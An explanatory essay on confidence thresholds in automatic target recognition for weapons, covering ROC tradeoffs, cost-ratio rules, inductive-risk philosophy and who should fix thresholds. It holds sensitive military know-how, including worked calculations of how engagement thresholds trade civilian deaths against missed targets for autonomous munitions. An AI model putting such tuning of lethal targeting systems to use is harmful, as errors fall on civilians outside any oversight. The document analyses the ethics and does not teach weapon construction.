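# Who Sets the Confidence Threshold in Machine Target Identification, and What the Choice Implies

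## How a confidence score becomes a target identification

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and classify objects of military interest in data from a camera, radar or other sensor. Armed forces have relied on simple forms of it for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which uses radar to detect, track and fire on incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. Navies have used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now extending the technique to more kinds of targets and places, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In some of these places, the objects of interest look much like civilian ones.

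Target identification software usually gives each person or object it detects a confidence score, typically a number between 0 and 1. Someone has to set the threshold, which is the score required for a detection to count as a target. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of real threats the software misses but increases the number of civilians and civilian objects it misidentifies as targets.

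### From sensor frame to output

When a drone's camera sends back an image of a country road with a lorry half hidden under trees, the software first looks for places in the image that deserve closer study. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, describes the traditional design, in which a "prescreener" picks out anomalies and a classifier then separates targets from clutter, meaning background objects that resemble targets.

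A prescreener can be crude. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors for drones that search for missing people. One detector keeps any patch of 2 to 900 pixels that stands out enough from its surroundings, then passes at most the 128 strongest patches in a thermal frame to a small neural network for scoring. This first step kept about 91 percent of the people in the thermal images. Most of the other 9 percent never received a score, so no choice of threshold could recover them.

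Many current detectors do both jobs with a single neural network. In *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024) describe such a network as producing a box around each object, a class label and a score from 0 to 1. They say only that the score "intends to provide" a level of confidence. Their caution is warranted, because a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, which is not guaranteed.

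A detector's label can be no more specific than the classes its developers chose. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detector on a new European military dataset that contains T-72 tanks and self-propelled howitzers as well as ordinary cars and vans. To give models trained on civilian pictures a fair test, they merged all of these into one class, "vehicle". A detector using that class could label every object correctly, and its user still could not tell from the label whether an object was a tank or a van.

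Suppose the system labels the lorry "military truck" with a score of 0.7. The last step compares that score with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the output lists the lorry as a target, with its position, but if the threshold is 0.8, the output leaves out the same lorry in the same picture.

Real systems often contain several such settings. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose developers used a general threshold of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.75 for detections that only one type of sensor supported. Software that gives its user only a yes or a no still has adjustable settings, as the textbook chapter notes, but the user cannot see them.

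### Four outcomes and their rates

An object either is a target or is not, and the system either flags it or does not. That makes four outcomes. A flagged target is a true positive, and a target that the system fails to flag is a false negative, or miss. A civilian vehicle that it flags is a false positive, and one that it leaves alone is a true negative. Three ratios do most of the work:

- True positive rate = true positives ÷ all real targets. Papers on detection usually call this recall.
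- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all things that are not targets.
- Precision = true positives ÷ everything the system flagged.

The first two measures describe how the system treats each kind of object. Precision is the share of the system's "targets" that are real, which is what a person looking at the output wants to know. It depends on how many real targets there were to find as well as on the classifier.

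Counting the outcomes takes more judgment than the definitions suggest. If military trucks are targets and the software flags a truck of the same model in civilian hands, test designers have to decide whether that is a mistake. According to the chapter, they can put such objects in a "don't care" class that doesn't affect the result. For a weapon used near civilians, that would leave out the error that matters most.

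Calculating a false positive rate also requires a count of everything the software could wrongly flag, and a camera frame contains no definite number of such things. Engineers therefore often count false alarms per frame, per square kilometre or per hour. In video, a single rock could count as 30 false alarms a second or as one, depending on the counting rule. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, warns that another common measure, the share of the image that false alarms cover, can undercount small ones. Very low rates are hard to verify. To confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would need to know the true contents of an area nearly the size of Connecticut, by the chapter's estimate.

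### Moving the threshold

An invented example avoids these complications, because it deals only with vehicles, each of them plainly civilian or military. Suppose that the scores of civilian vehicles form a bell curve, and that the scores of military vehicles form a second bell curve of the same width whose centre lies 2.9 standard deviations higher. (Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot form exact bell curves. These are raw scores, which the software converts to the 0-to-1 scale by a formula that keeps their order, so each threshold on one scale has its match on the other.)

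The two curves overlap because some civilian vehicles look more military than some military ones, so no threshold can separate the groups completely. If t is the threshold, in standard deviations above the civilian average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the true positive rate is 1 − Φ(t − 2.9). The table shows three thresholds, with counts for 10,000 civilian and 1,000 military vehicles.

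| Setting | t | False positive rate | True positive rate | Civilian vehicles flagged | Military vehicles missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.64 | 5% | 90% | 500 | 100 | 64% |
| B | 2.58 | 0.5% | 63% | 50 | 370 | 93% |
| C | 3.29 | 0.05% | 35% | 5 | 650 | 99% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that one threshold produces for one classifier under given conditions. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed in the 1950s. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along this curve but not off it, so one error rate falls only as the other rises.

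The number of military vehicles missed for each civilian vehicle spared also rises. Going from A to B spares 450 civilian vehicles and misses 270 more military ones, about 0.6 for each one spared. Going from B to C spares another 45 and misses another 280, about 6 for each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how many times worse one considers a false positive than a miss.

A better sensor or model changes the ROC curve itself. If the two bell curves lay 3.9 standard deviations apart, a threshold of 3.0 would flag 0.13 percent of civilian vehicles and find 82 percent of military ones, which beats setting B on both counts. Somebody would still have to pick a point on the new ROC curve.

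Real detectors show the same pattern, usually with worse numbers. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, trained a model to recognise damaged buildings in satellite radar images. Damaged buildings are not targets, but the team published full figures at two thresholds. At 0.5, the model found 84.6 percent of the damaged sites with a precision of 67.1 percent, and it wrongly flagged 22 percent of the undamaged ones. At 0.655, precision rose to 90.3 percent and false positives fell to 2.7 percent of undamaged sites, but the model found only 46.5 percent of the damaged ones. Two equal bell curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart would give almost exactly these results, so the bell-curve picture is a fair approximation here. The invented vehicle classifier, with a separation of 2.9 standard deviations, is much better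 than this real one.

Drone detectors from 2026 that look for people and objects face the same tradeoff. In *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026), a threshold of 2, on a scale that goes above 1, gave 85.7 percent precision and 35.4 percent recall. A threshold of 3 raised precision to 98.6 percent but lowered recall. Venkat and Anjali ran a standard detector over mountain search images with 3,091 labelled people in 1,582 frames. At a strict setting, it found 45.1 percent of them with 0.87 false alarms per frame, and at a looser one, 53.1 percent with 1.68. That works out to about 250 more people found and nearly 1,300 more false alarms at the looser setting, or about five false alarms for each extra person.

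In another test, the drone sent its 16 most promising image crops per frame to a larger network on the ground, which scored them again. Recall on the same crops rose from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame, but that change varied so much between the 15 test locations that it may be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a better model improves recall, but it is less clear that it reduces false alarms.

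Much of the published work does not show how precision and recall change with the threshold. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector for soldiers, tanks and artillery, among other classes. They gave one pair of figures for each kind of image, for example 75 percent precision and 62 percent recall on simulated thermal pictures, so a reader cannot tell what a stricter threshold would do. Other researchers report average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which combines all thresholds into one number. The best models that Liezenga and colleagues tested approached 30 percent average precision without any training on military images. This measure is useful for ranking models, but a commander cannot use it to work out how many civilian vehicles a given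 threshold would flag.

Raising the threshold can never increase recall, since it only removes detections. Precision usually rises, but Karlson and colleagues point out that it can fall if most of the removed detections were correct.

### Nomination and engagement

A threshold's effect depends on what happens to the detections that pass it. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems, which produce assessments and recommendations for people, from autonomous weapons, which apply force themselves. The US Department of Defense defines the latter as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In a decision-support system, detections above the nomination threshold go to a person for review. An autonomous weapon instead has an engagement threshold, and may attack whatever scores above it. The score is one filter among several, since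 people have normally chosen the category of target beforehand and military targeting procedures narrow the list of candidates in stages.

A single system could use setting A for nomination and setting C for engagement. With the same 11,000 vehicles, the weapon could attack 355 without review, 5 of them civilian. Another 1,045 would go to a reviewer, and 495 of those, nearly half, would be civilian. The system would miss the remaining 100 military vehicles. A false positive at A takes some of the reviewer's time, provided that the reviewer catches it, but no one would review a false positive at C before the weapon attacked.

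Drone detection already has something like this middle band. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) examines software that detects the radio link between a drone and its controller, and can mistake a controller on its own for a drone in flight. For the Phantom, a popular drone, an ordinary threshold confirmed 70 percent of the real links, but also 70 percent of the cases with only a controller. A stricter rule with a "defer" option confirmed 25 percent and 5 percent respectively, and left half of the cases undecided.

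Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculate how the engagement threshold affects a weapon that can attack only once. Their munition searches an area that holds one target and, in their example, an average of about 25 objects it might mistake for one. A target report from the sensor is enough to authorise an attack. The setting that maximises the chance of attacking the real target recognises 72 percent of targets on encounter. With that setting, the munition has a 53.5 percent chance of attacking the target and a 31.8 percent chance of attacking something else. A looser setting would lower the first probability and raise the second, because the munition would more often attack a wrong object before it reached the target. When Kish and colleagues cap the chance of a wrong attack at 20 percent, the threshold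 has to rise, and the chance of attacking the target drops to 48.3 percent.

They also let the threshold change during the flight. With no cap, the best schedule loosens it steadily towards the end, because an unused munition has no value in the calculation. The munition would therefore attack an object in the last minutes that it would have passed over in the first, on an identical score. The gain over a constant threshold was small, at most 3.4 percent, but the result shows that the best setting depends on the mission as much as on the image, even when the only aim is to maximise a formula.

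Someone still has to choose the cap before the formula can be used, and engineers in other fields also have to choose their own rule for picking a threshold from the curve. For the damage map, Dietrich and colleagues fixed precision at 90 percent to keep false alarms manageable, and gave users a slider for changing the threshold. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), which tracks drones with mobile-phone base stations, sets its thresholds at the 5th percentile of the scores of real drones, to miss fewer of them. *SULAND v2* (2026), a landmine-detection benchmark, uses the threshold with the highest F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. The paper acknowledges that a missed mine can have serious consequences, but it uses the threshold to compare models, not to clear land. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a deployed threshold of 0.025,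 which confirms 99.4 percent of obstacles with a precision of 66.4 percent, although 0.080 had the better F1 score.

None of these rules comes from the scores, and nothing in the two bell curves favours A, B or C. Each rule reflects a view of which error is worse in that line of work. People may easily agree on that view in braking or mapping, but they disagree when the vehicles may hold soldiers or a family. Kish and colleagues write that "the designer or mission planner" sets the cap on wrong attacks, and these are different people with different knowledge and duties. Others would give at least part of the decision to lawmakers or political leaders, and some hold that no score can justify an attack on a person.

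## Why choosing a threshold is a value judgment

Engineers in many fields choose a threshold with a formula. It uses the probability that an object is a target and the severity of the two possible mistakes to find the threshold with the lowest expected harm. Sensor data can help estimate the probability, but severity has to be judged some other way, and people who agree about every image can still disagree about how severe the mistakes are.

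### From costs to a threshold

Suppose software has detected a lorry, and let p be the probability that the lorry is a target. Attacking is a mistake if the lorry is civilian, which has probability 1 − p. Call the cost of that false positive C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake if the lorry is a target, which has probability p. Call the cost of that miss C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

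- expected cost of attacking = (1 − p) × C_FP
- expected cost of holding fire = p × C_FN

Attacking costs less when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides turns this into C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to attack only when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave a general version of the rule for any two-class classifier. He also showed that only relative costs matter, so doubling both costs, or counting in dollars instead of lives, doesn't change the threshold. People can therefore use the rule without putting a price on a life. They only need the cost ratio r, which is how many times worse a false positive is than a miss, and the threshold is then r / (r + 1).

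A threshold also implies a cost ratio. Anyone who attacks when the probability is above t, and wants the lowest expected cost, is treating a mistaken attack as t / (1 − t) times as costly as a missed target.

| Threshold | What it implies about the two errors |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | A miss is 3 times worse than a false positive |
| 0.5 | The two are equally bad |
| 0.9 | A false positive is 9 times worse |
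| 0.99 | A false positive is 99 times worse |

A threshold of 0.99 puts eleven times as much weight on a false positive, relative to a missed target, as a threshold of 0.9. Small differences near the top of the scale therefore matter more than they appear to.

The 0.5 row matters most in practice because 0.5 is the threshold used when nobody chooses one. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, and so classify as if the threshold were 0.5. A programmer who leaves that default in place treats attacking a civilian and missing a soldier as equally bad.

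This reasoning applies to probabilities, and a confidence score may not be one. Elkan mentions a family of simple classifiers whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 but still rank objects in roughly the right order. If detections that score 0.9 are correct only 70 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.9 implies a cost ratio of about 2.3 instead of 9. He suggests testing to find which score corresponds to the desired probability.

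*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to software that decides whether a donated kidney should stay in the ordinary sequence of offers. It assigns a penalty of 1 to wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence and a penalty of β to wrongly taking it out, which makes the threshold 1 / (1 + β). The main results use β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of 2/3. The paper also tests values of β from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.1. The kidneys and the predictions are the same in every case, so they don't determine which threshold to use.

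### One lorry, several thresholds

Suppose the probability that the lorry is a rocket launcher is 0.75. If it is a launcher and nobody attacks it, its rockets will kill two people. If it is an ordinary lorry with a family in it, an attack will kill four. If every death counts the same, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, so attacking is the better choice under the rule. The expected number of deaths is 1 (a quarter of four) from attacking and 1.5 (three quarters of two) from holding fire.

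The threshold can change even when the picture and the probability stay the same. If the crew can wait for a second drone, and waiting would halve the expected deaths from a miss, the threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the rule favours holding fire. Without the second drone, if the commander believes that causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, the threshold becomes 40 / (40 + 2), or 0.95. If the commander instead gives the two people under the rockets double weight because they are the commander's own soldiers, it falls to 0.5.

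Only some of these changes are moral. Whether waiting would halve the danger is a factual question, although the classifier has no information about it. The factor of ten and the double weight for one's own side are moral views. The plain body count at the start is also a moral view, since it treats killing and failing to save as equally bad, which many people reject. Perfect knowledge of the road, the lorry and the rockets would settle the figures of four and two, but not the factor of ten.

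The assumption that correct decisions have zero cost hides another value judgment. In Elkan's general version, C_FN becomes the extra cost of holding fire rather than attacking when the object is a target. If attacking a real launcher would kill one bystander, the attack saves one life on balance instead of two, and the threshold is 0.8. If it would instead kill only the launcher's crew of two, and their deaths count like anyone else's, the attack saves no lives on balance and the threshold is 1, so the rule never favours an attack. Getting a threshold below 1 in this second case requires counting enemy soldiers' lives for less.

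Careless accounting can also change the threshold. Elkan warns that people tend to measure different costs from different baselines, and he found an error of this kind in the published cost table for a set of German loan records. In the lorry case, an analyst might count two lives saved for a correct attack and the same two lives lost for a miss. This double counting lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5, even though nobody's moral views have changed.

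The harm from a mistake also varies from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments and bears the loss from any fraud. With his figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 34 percent, and a $2,000 payment if it is above about 3 percent. A single threshold for a whole mission treats a lorry on an empty road the same as a lorry outside a school.

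Even the aim of keeping expected loss low is optional. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that people who cannot say how likely each possibility is should minimise the worst expected loss they could face. In the invented example of 10,000 civilian and 1,000 military vehicles, with four deaths for a false positive and two for a miss, Wald's rule leads to the loose setting A. Minimising expected loss leads to the stricter B, because it takes into account that civilian vehicles are ten times as common, which Wald's rule ignores. If every flagged vehicle came under attack, A would lead to about 2,200 deaths and B to about 940. Wald's rule is a poor choice when the mix of vehicles is known, but it may not be on an unfamiliar battlefield.

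### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's answer

Philosophers of science had discussed the same question about scientists half a century earlier. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) wanted a better argument that scientists make value judgments than the usual ones, that they choose which problems to study or that they are only human. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How sure we need to be, he wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be".

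Richard Rudner argued that we would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

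The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". The argument also applies to the hypothesis "this lorry is a launcher". Rudner thought that it held for any measure of the strength of evidence, and Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, agrees that at first sight it survives a switch from probabilities to degrees of confirmation or belief. So even if a confidence score is badly calibrated, somebody still has to decide how high is high enough.

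Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the first premise, arguing that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, and that a physician may want to give the vaccine to a child and a veterinarian to a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use to expect. Any standard the scientist applies will therefore be wrong for somebody, and even the strictest will be too strict for those with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each weigh the consequences.

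Jeffrey and Rudner agreed that choosing a threshold involves values. Jeffrey accepted that acting on a hypothesis requires a judgment about how serious an error would be, and denied only that making this judgment was the scientist's job.

Rudner and Jeffrey mainly disagree over whether the probability itself is free of value judgments, and their arguments on this point are about equally strong logically. Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's argument and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view and might be fatal to it.

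### Judgments inside the probability

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, strengthened Rudner's position by looking at how scientists produce their evidence. Her main case is a study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to rats for two years and then examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of female rat liver at least three times, for the original report in 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and the paper industry in 1990, and the number of rats with tumours changed each time. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote.

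A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, making dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous. Blind reading would help if the slides gave no clue to the dose, but pathologists could recognise other damage in the livers of the heavily dosed rats. The 1990 reading led to looser regulation in Maine. Douglas argues that whoever produces a cancer rate has already taken risks on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator can't tell which risks those were.

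Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and some of those examples are borderline. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, describes how troops in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. An annotator labelling similar footage would have to decide whether the object in a girl's hand is a weapon. If annotators label doubtful objects as weapons to protect troops, the classifier will learn to do the same, and a confidence score of 0.8 will mean an 80 percent chance that an annotator would have labelled the object a weapon. Calibration tests would not reveal this bias if the same annotators labelled the test data.

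This problem for Jeffrey's position is more serious for some targets than for others. Competent annotators will rarely disagree about a tank in an open field, so a probability that something is a tank can come close to the neutral report he had in mind. They will disagree far more about whether a person is a fighter, so that probability is less neutral, and a mistake about it is more likely to kill a civilian.

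Reporting a probability can also involve value judgments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but argues that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgments when they communicate their results. For example, if a targeting display shows red, amber and green boxes instead of probabilities, whoever chose the cut-offs for the colours has decided what counts as worth a commander's attention.

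Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, goes further for classifiers with two classes. Developers can train such a model to treat one kind of error as more costly than the other, and different cost ratios produce different models from the same data. The ratio therefore shapes the model itself as well as the final cut-off. In his example, a bank that values security over risk-taking will treat a bad loan as more costly than a lost customer, and will end up with a different model from a bolder bank's. The data do not determine which model to build. Karaca still accepts part of Jeffrey's view. He thinks that measuring how well a finished model fits the test data is free of social values, and that only judging whether the fit is good enough for the intended use depends on them.

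Elkan, however, recommends training on the data as they are, getting the best probabilities possible, and bringing in the costs only afterwards, through the threshold. This applies Jeffrey's division of labour to software. A developer who follows this advice can keep the cost ratio out of the model, so Karaca's argument does more to show how values can enter during training than to show that the cost ratio must.

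Karaca's account has a further weakness when applied to weapons. He wants developers to take the cost ratio from the users' "inductive risk profile", the amount of risk that the intended users can bear. This is reasonable enough for a bank, which loses the money when a loan goes bad. But an army's false positives mainly harm people who are not users of the system, so the number the army can bear does not determine how many are acceptable.

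Some philosophers conclude that values enter into every part of machine learning. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, rejects the idea that they come in only through the data and the final decisions. She gives the example of a program that recognises human shapes, where we would tolerate more errors if it switched on an office light than if it steered a car. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds some of the reasoning in this literature too quick, because developers often have good technical grounds for preferring one method to another. But he agrees that applying those grounds involves value judgments. He also borrows a distinction between the reasons that move people and the reasons that would justify what they do. An engineer may leave a threshold at 0.5 out of habit, without thinking about civilians. Habit explains that choice, but justifying it would require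 comparing the two kinds of error.

### When no one is there to receive the probability

Jeffrey's scheme suits a decision aid, where the software outputs a score such as 0.75 and people decide what to do about it. The nomination and engagement thresholds also correspond to the standards of his veterinarian and his physician, since a detection may be good enough to send to a reviewer but not nearly good enough to justify an attack.

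Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that a decision consists in "the choice of a definite action" and not in accepting a hypothesis. A commander can believe that a lorry is probably a launcher and still hold fire, but a weapon acting on its own has no one to report to and is cleared to attack as soon as its score exceeds the engagement threshold. Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria*, wrote that statistical tests "give no final verdict" and only help the people who use them to reach one. They also thought that a person's full reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis can very rarely be put into numbers, whereas an autonomous weapon can take account only of reasons that somebody has put into numbers or code.

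The division of labour can survive if people make their value judgments earlier. Engineers could supply a classifier with well-tested probabilities, and before launch a commander could enter how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Similarly, in Wald's statistical work, which Jeffrey discusses, the experimenter chooses a rule before looking at the sample, and that rule fixes which hypothesis to accept for every possible result. Jeffrey objected that any such rule is best only for the choice its author had in mind, just as a rule made for decisions about monkeys is wrong for decisions about children.

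This is a serious limit for weapons. According to *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, a loitering munition (one that circles while it waits for a target) may strike hours or days after activation, and possibly miles away. The ratio would still be the commander's judgment, but a commander who chose it with a military convoy on a desert road in mind may have chosen badly for the village at the end of the road.

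Jeffrey allowed that the scientist could instead take on "the job of making a separate decision" for each use. A developer could do this by setting one threshold for air defence and another for open desert, but the developer would then be making value judgments, as Rudner argued. By Jeffrey's reasoning, a single factory setting for every customer and mission would be worse, because it amounts to approving the vaccine once for both children and monkeys. His argument therefore bears on who should set the threshold and how often, but it does not support the idea that engineers could find the right one by measurement.

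### A limit instead of an exchange rate

The cost formula treats a threshold as an exchange rate between dead civilians and missed targets. Many people would refuse to name such a rate because they believe a civilian's right not to be attacked should not be traded against military gains. They can still understand a threshold as a limit below which an attack is ruled out. Douglas points to a parallel in research ethics, where values can rule out an option as well as help weigh the consequences of error. For example, researchers may not experiment on people without consent, however reliable the results would be.

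A standard statistical method for setting limits comes from Neyman and Pearson (1933), who looked for rules that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The method caps the rate of one kind of error and then chooses, among the tests that respect the cap, the one that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. For targeting, one might cap the false positive rate at 0.5 percent and then find as many targets as possible, which gives setting B for the invented vehicles. This doesn't require estimating how many targets there are or putting a number on the harm of a miss.

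Engineers who work on driver assistance test thresholds against preset limits. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure for detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner. A threshold passes in a given driving condition only if an error measure stays below a preset limit even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval. It fails if the measure exceeds the limit even at the optimistic end. Anything in between counts as undetermined, and the paper warns that such a result can hide a breach of the limit. The data can show that a detector exceeds its limit, but they don't determine what the limit should be or how much statistical confidence is enough.

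A cap on the share of civilian vehicles flagged and a fixed ratio between the two kinds of error can lead to the same threshold, but they can lead to different ones when circumstances change. At setting B, sparing one more civilian vehicle means missing about 2.6 more military ones. A commander who caps civilian flags at 0.5 percent therefore chooses the same threshold as one who considers flagging a civilian vehicle about 2.6 times as bad as missing a military one. If both commanders then get the better classifier, whose bell curves lie 3.9 standard deviations apart instead of 2.9, their choices differ. The commander with the cap stays at 0.5 percent, flags 50 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles, and now misses only 93 of the 1,000 military ones. The commander with the ratio raises the threshold, flags about 27 civilian vehicles and misses about 133 military ones.

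A cap is therefore a different kind of commitment, though it compares poorly in this example. The commander who refused to trade lives used the whole improvement to find more targets, while the one who was willing to trade used part of it to spare civilians. A cap alone gives a commander no reason to go below it, so anyone who adopts one out of respect for civilians' rights would probably want to add a duty to go lower where possible.

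What the cap applies to also matters. A cap on the false positive rate limits the risk to each civilian vehicle that the system scores, but it does not limit how weak the evidence against a particular vehicle may be. At setting B, 93 percent of the flagged vehicles are military, but a vehicle that only just passes the threshold has a 72 percent chance of being military. People who think of rights as protecting individuals may therefore prefer a minimum for p, like the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The doubt rule, under which a person is presumed civilian in case of doubt, is closer to a minimum for p than to a cap on the false positive rate.

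A limit on the risk to civilians needs a number, whichever form the limit takes. That number can be zero only if the system never attacks, because the system will misidentify some civilians as targets at any threshold. Anyone who would allow some attacks has accepted a risk above zero and has to say how much.

Requiring a machine to misidentify targets no more often than soldiers do is also a value judgment. CNA reports that misidentification was behind about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Adopting the human error rate as the limit means deciding that this record was acceptable, or at least that machines need not improve on it. Others would demand a tenth of the human rate, and testing could not prove them wrong.

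Jerzy Neyman thought that the method he invented with Pearson still required a choice about which error is more important to avoid. Rudner quotes Neyman's 1950 textbook, which calls this question "a subjective matter". Rudner, however, thought that such judgments could be better or worse, and wanted a "science of ethics" to improve them, though he expected it to take generations. He thought the first step was for the people who make these judgments to notice that they are making them.

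## The case for fixing the threshold during design and testing

The main argument for fixing the threshold before a system leaves testing is that developers and testers can measure the errors each threshold produces, and a commander usually can't. Engineers may still seem the wrong people to choose it if the choice means judging how bad each kind of mistake is. Under this approach, developers and testers would choose one setting, senior officials would approve the system at that setting, and units in the field would not change it.

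### What testers know and commanders don't

A tester has scores for thousands of objects and knows what each one was, which is enough to work out the rates of false alarms and missed targets at every possible threshold. A commander sees only the detections that passed the threshold, not the missed targets, and after a strike it can be hard to tell what a burnt-out lorry was carrying. A crew may come to feel that the software flags too much or too little, but that impression isn't enough to set the threshold.

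Low error rates also take a lot of data to confirm. If testers see no errors in n independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To confirm setting B of the invented vehicle example, which flags 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles, they would need to run about 600 civilian vehicles through the system without a false alarm. Setting C, at 0.05 percent, needs about 6,000, which is more correctly labelled civilian vehicles than any unit will collect between missions.

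Changing the threshold in the field also puts the system into a state that nobody has tested. Testers who keep the classifier's scores can calculate its error rates at any threshold without flying again, but they can't so easily calculate the effect on everything that depends on the classifier. A looser nomination threshold may send reviewers more detections than they can check. With the search munition that Kish and colleagues modelled, a crew that loosened the threshold too far would hit fewer targets, because each munition can attack only once. These effects are a good reason to forbid untested settings, though testers could also address them by testing three settings instead of one.

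A fixed threshold also makes strikes easier to investigate. If a weapon has one approved setting, investigators looking into a strike on a civilian lorry can feed the same image to the same software and see whether it behaved as its makers promised, without first having to find out where the crew had set the threshold. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggest that digital logs could help with this kind of tracing, but add that nobody yet understands well how autonomous weapons will affect investigations in practice.

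### Choices that come before the threshold

Designers make many of the choices that determine a system's errors, whatever the threshold. They first choose the list of classes. A network trained only on the classes "rocket launcher", "tank" and background has to put a mobile crane into one of the three. They also write the rules for labelling the training images. If the rules exclude any lorry that is more than half hidden, the network learns to treat such lorries as background, and testers who follow the same rules won't count them as misses.

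Kerns (2007), a US Air Force captain, describes this stage frankly in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*. He built a spreadsheet to compare five rules that turn scores into target names. His sponsor gave him the rules and the scores from 3,893 test runs, but no thresholds. Each detection had five scores, four measuring its similarity to particular vehicles and one measuring its similarity to clutter. Kerns gave the vehicles placeholder names, including Tiger and Bradley.

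The rules can give different answers for identical scores. Suppose an object scores 0.60 as a Tiger, 0.55 as clutter and close to zero as anything else, and the thresholds are 0.70 for every vehicle and 0.40 for clutter. The rule that picks the highest score reports a Tiger. Another rule picks the highest score only if it meets its own threshold, so it reports "unknown". A third picks the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, which is clutter, so the operator sees no target. The rules also need a way to break ties. Kerns chose whichever class was further left in the data file, so a tie between Tiger and Bradley went to Tiger, though he conceded that declining to name a target was arguably appropriate. Because the Bradley is an American vehicle, a file with real class names could have a column order that decides whether a vehicle with tied scores is identified as friend or foe.

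Training can shift the scores themselves. Karaca's point that developers may build a cost ratio into a model has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that errors on civilian examples count w times as much as errors on targets during training. An ideally trained network will then give an object with probability p of being a target a score of

p / (p + w(1 − p))

With w = 9, an object that is 90 percent likely to be a target scores only 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 on this network is as strict as 0.9 on an unweighted one. A commander who knew only the threshold would think the system reckless, and raising the threshold to 0.9 would require a probability of nearly 99 percent.

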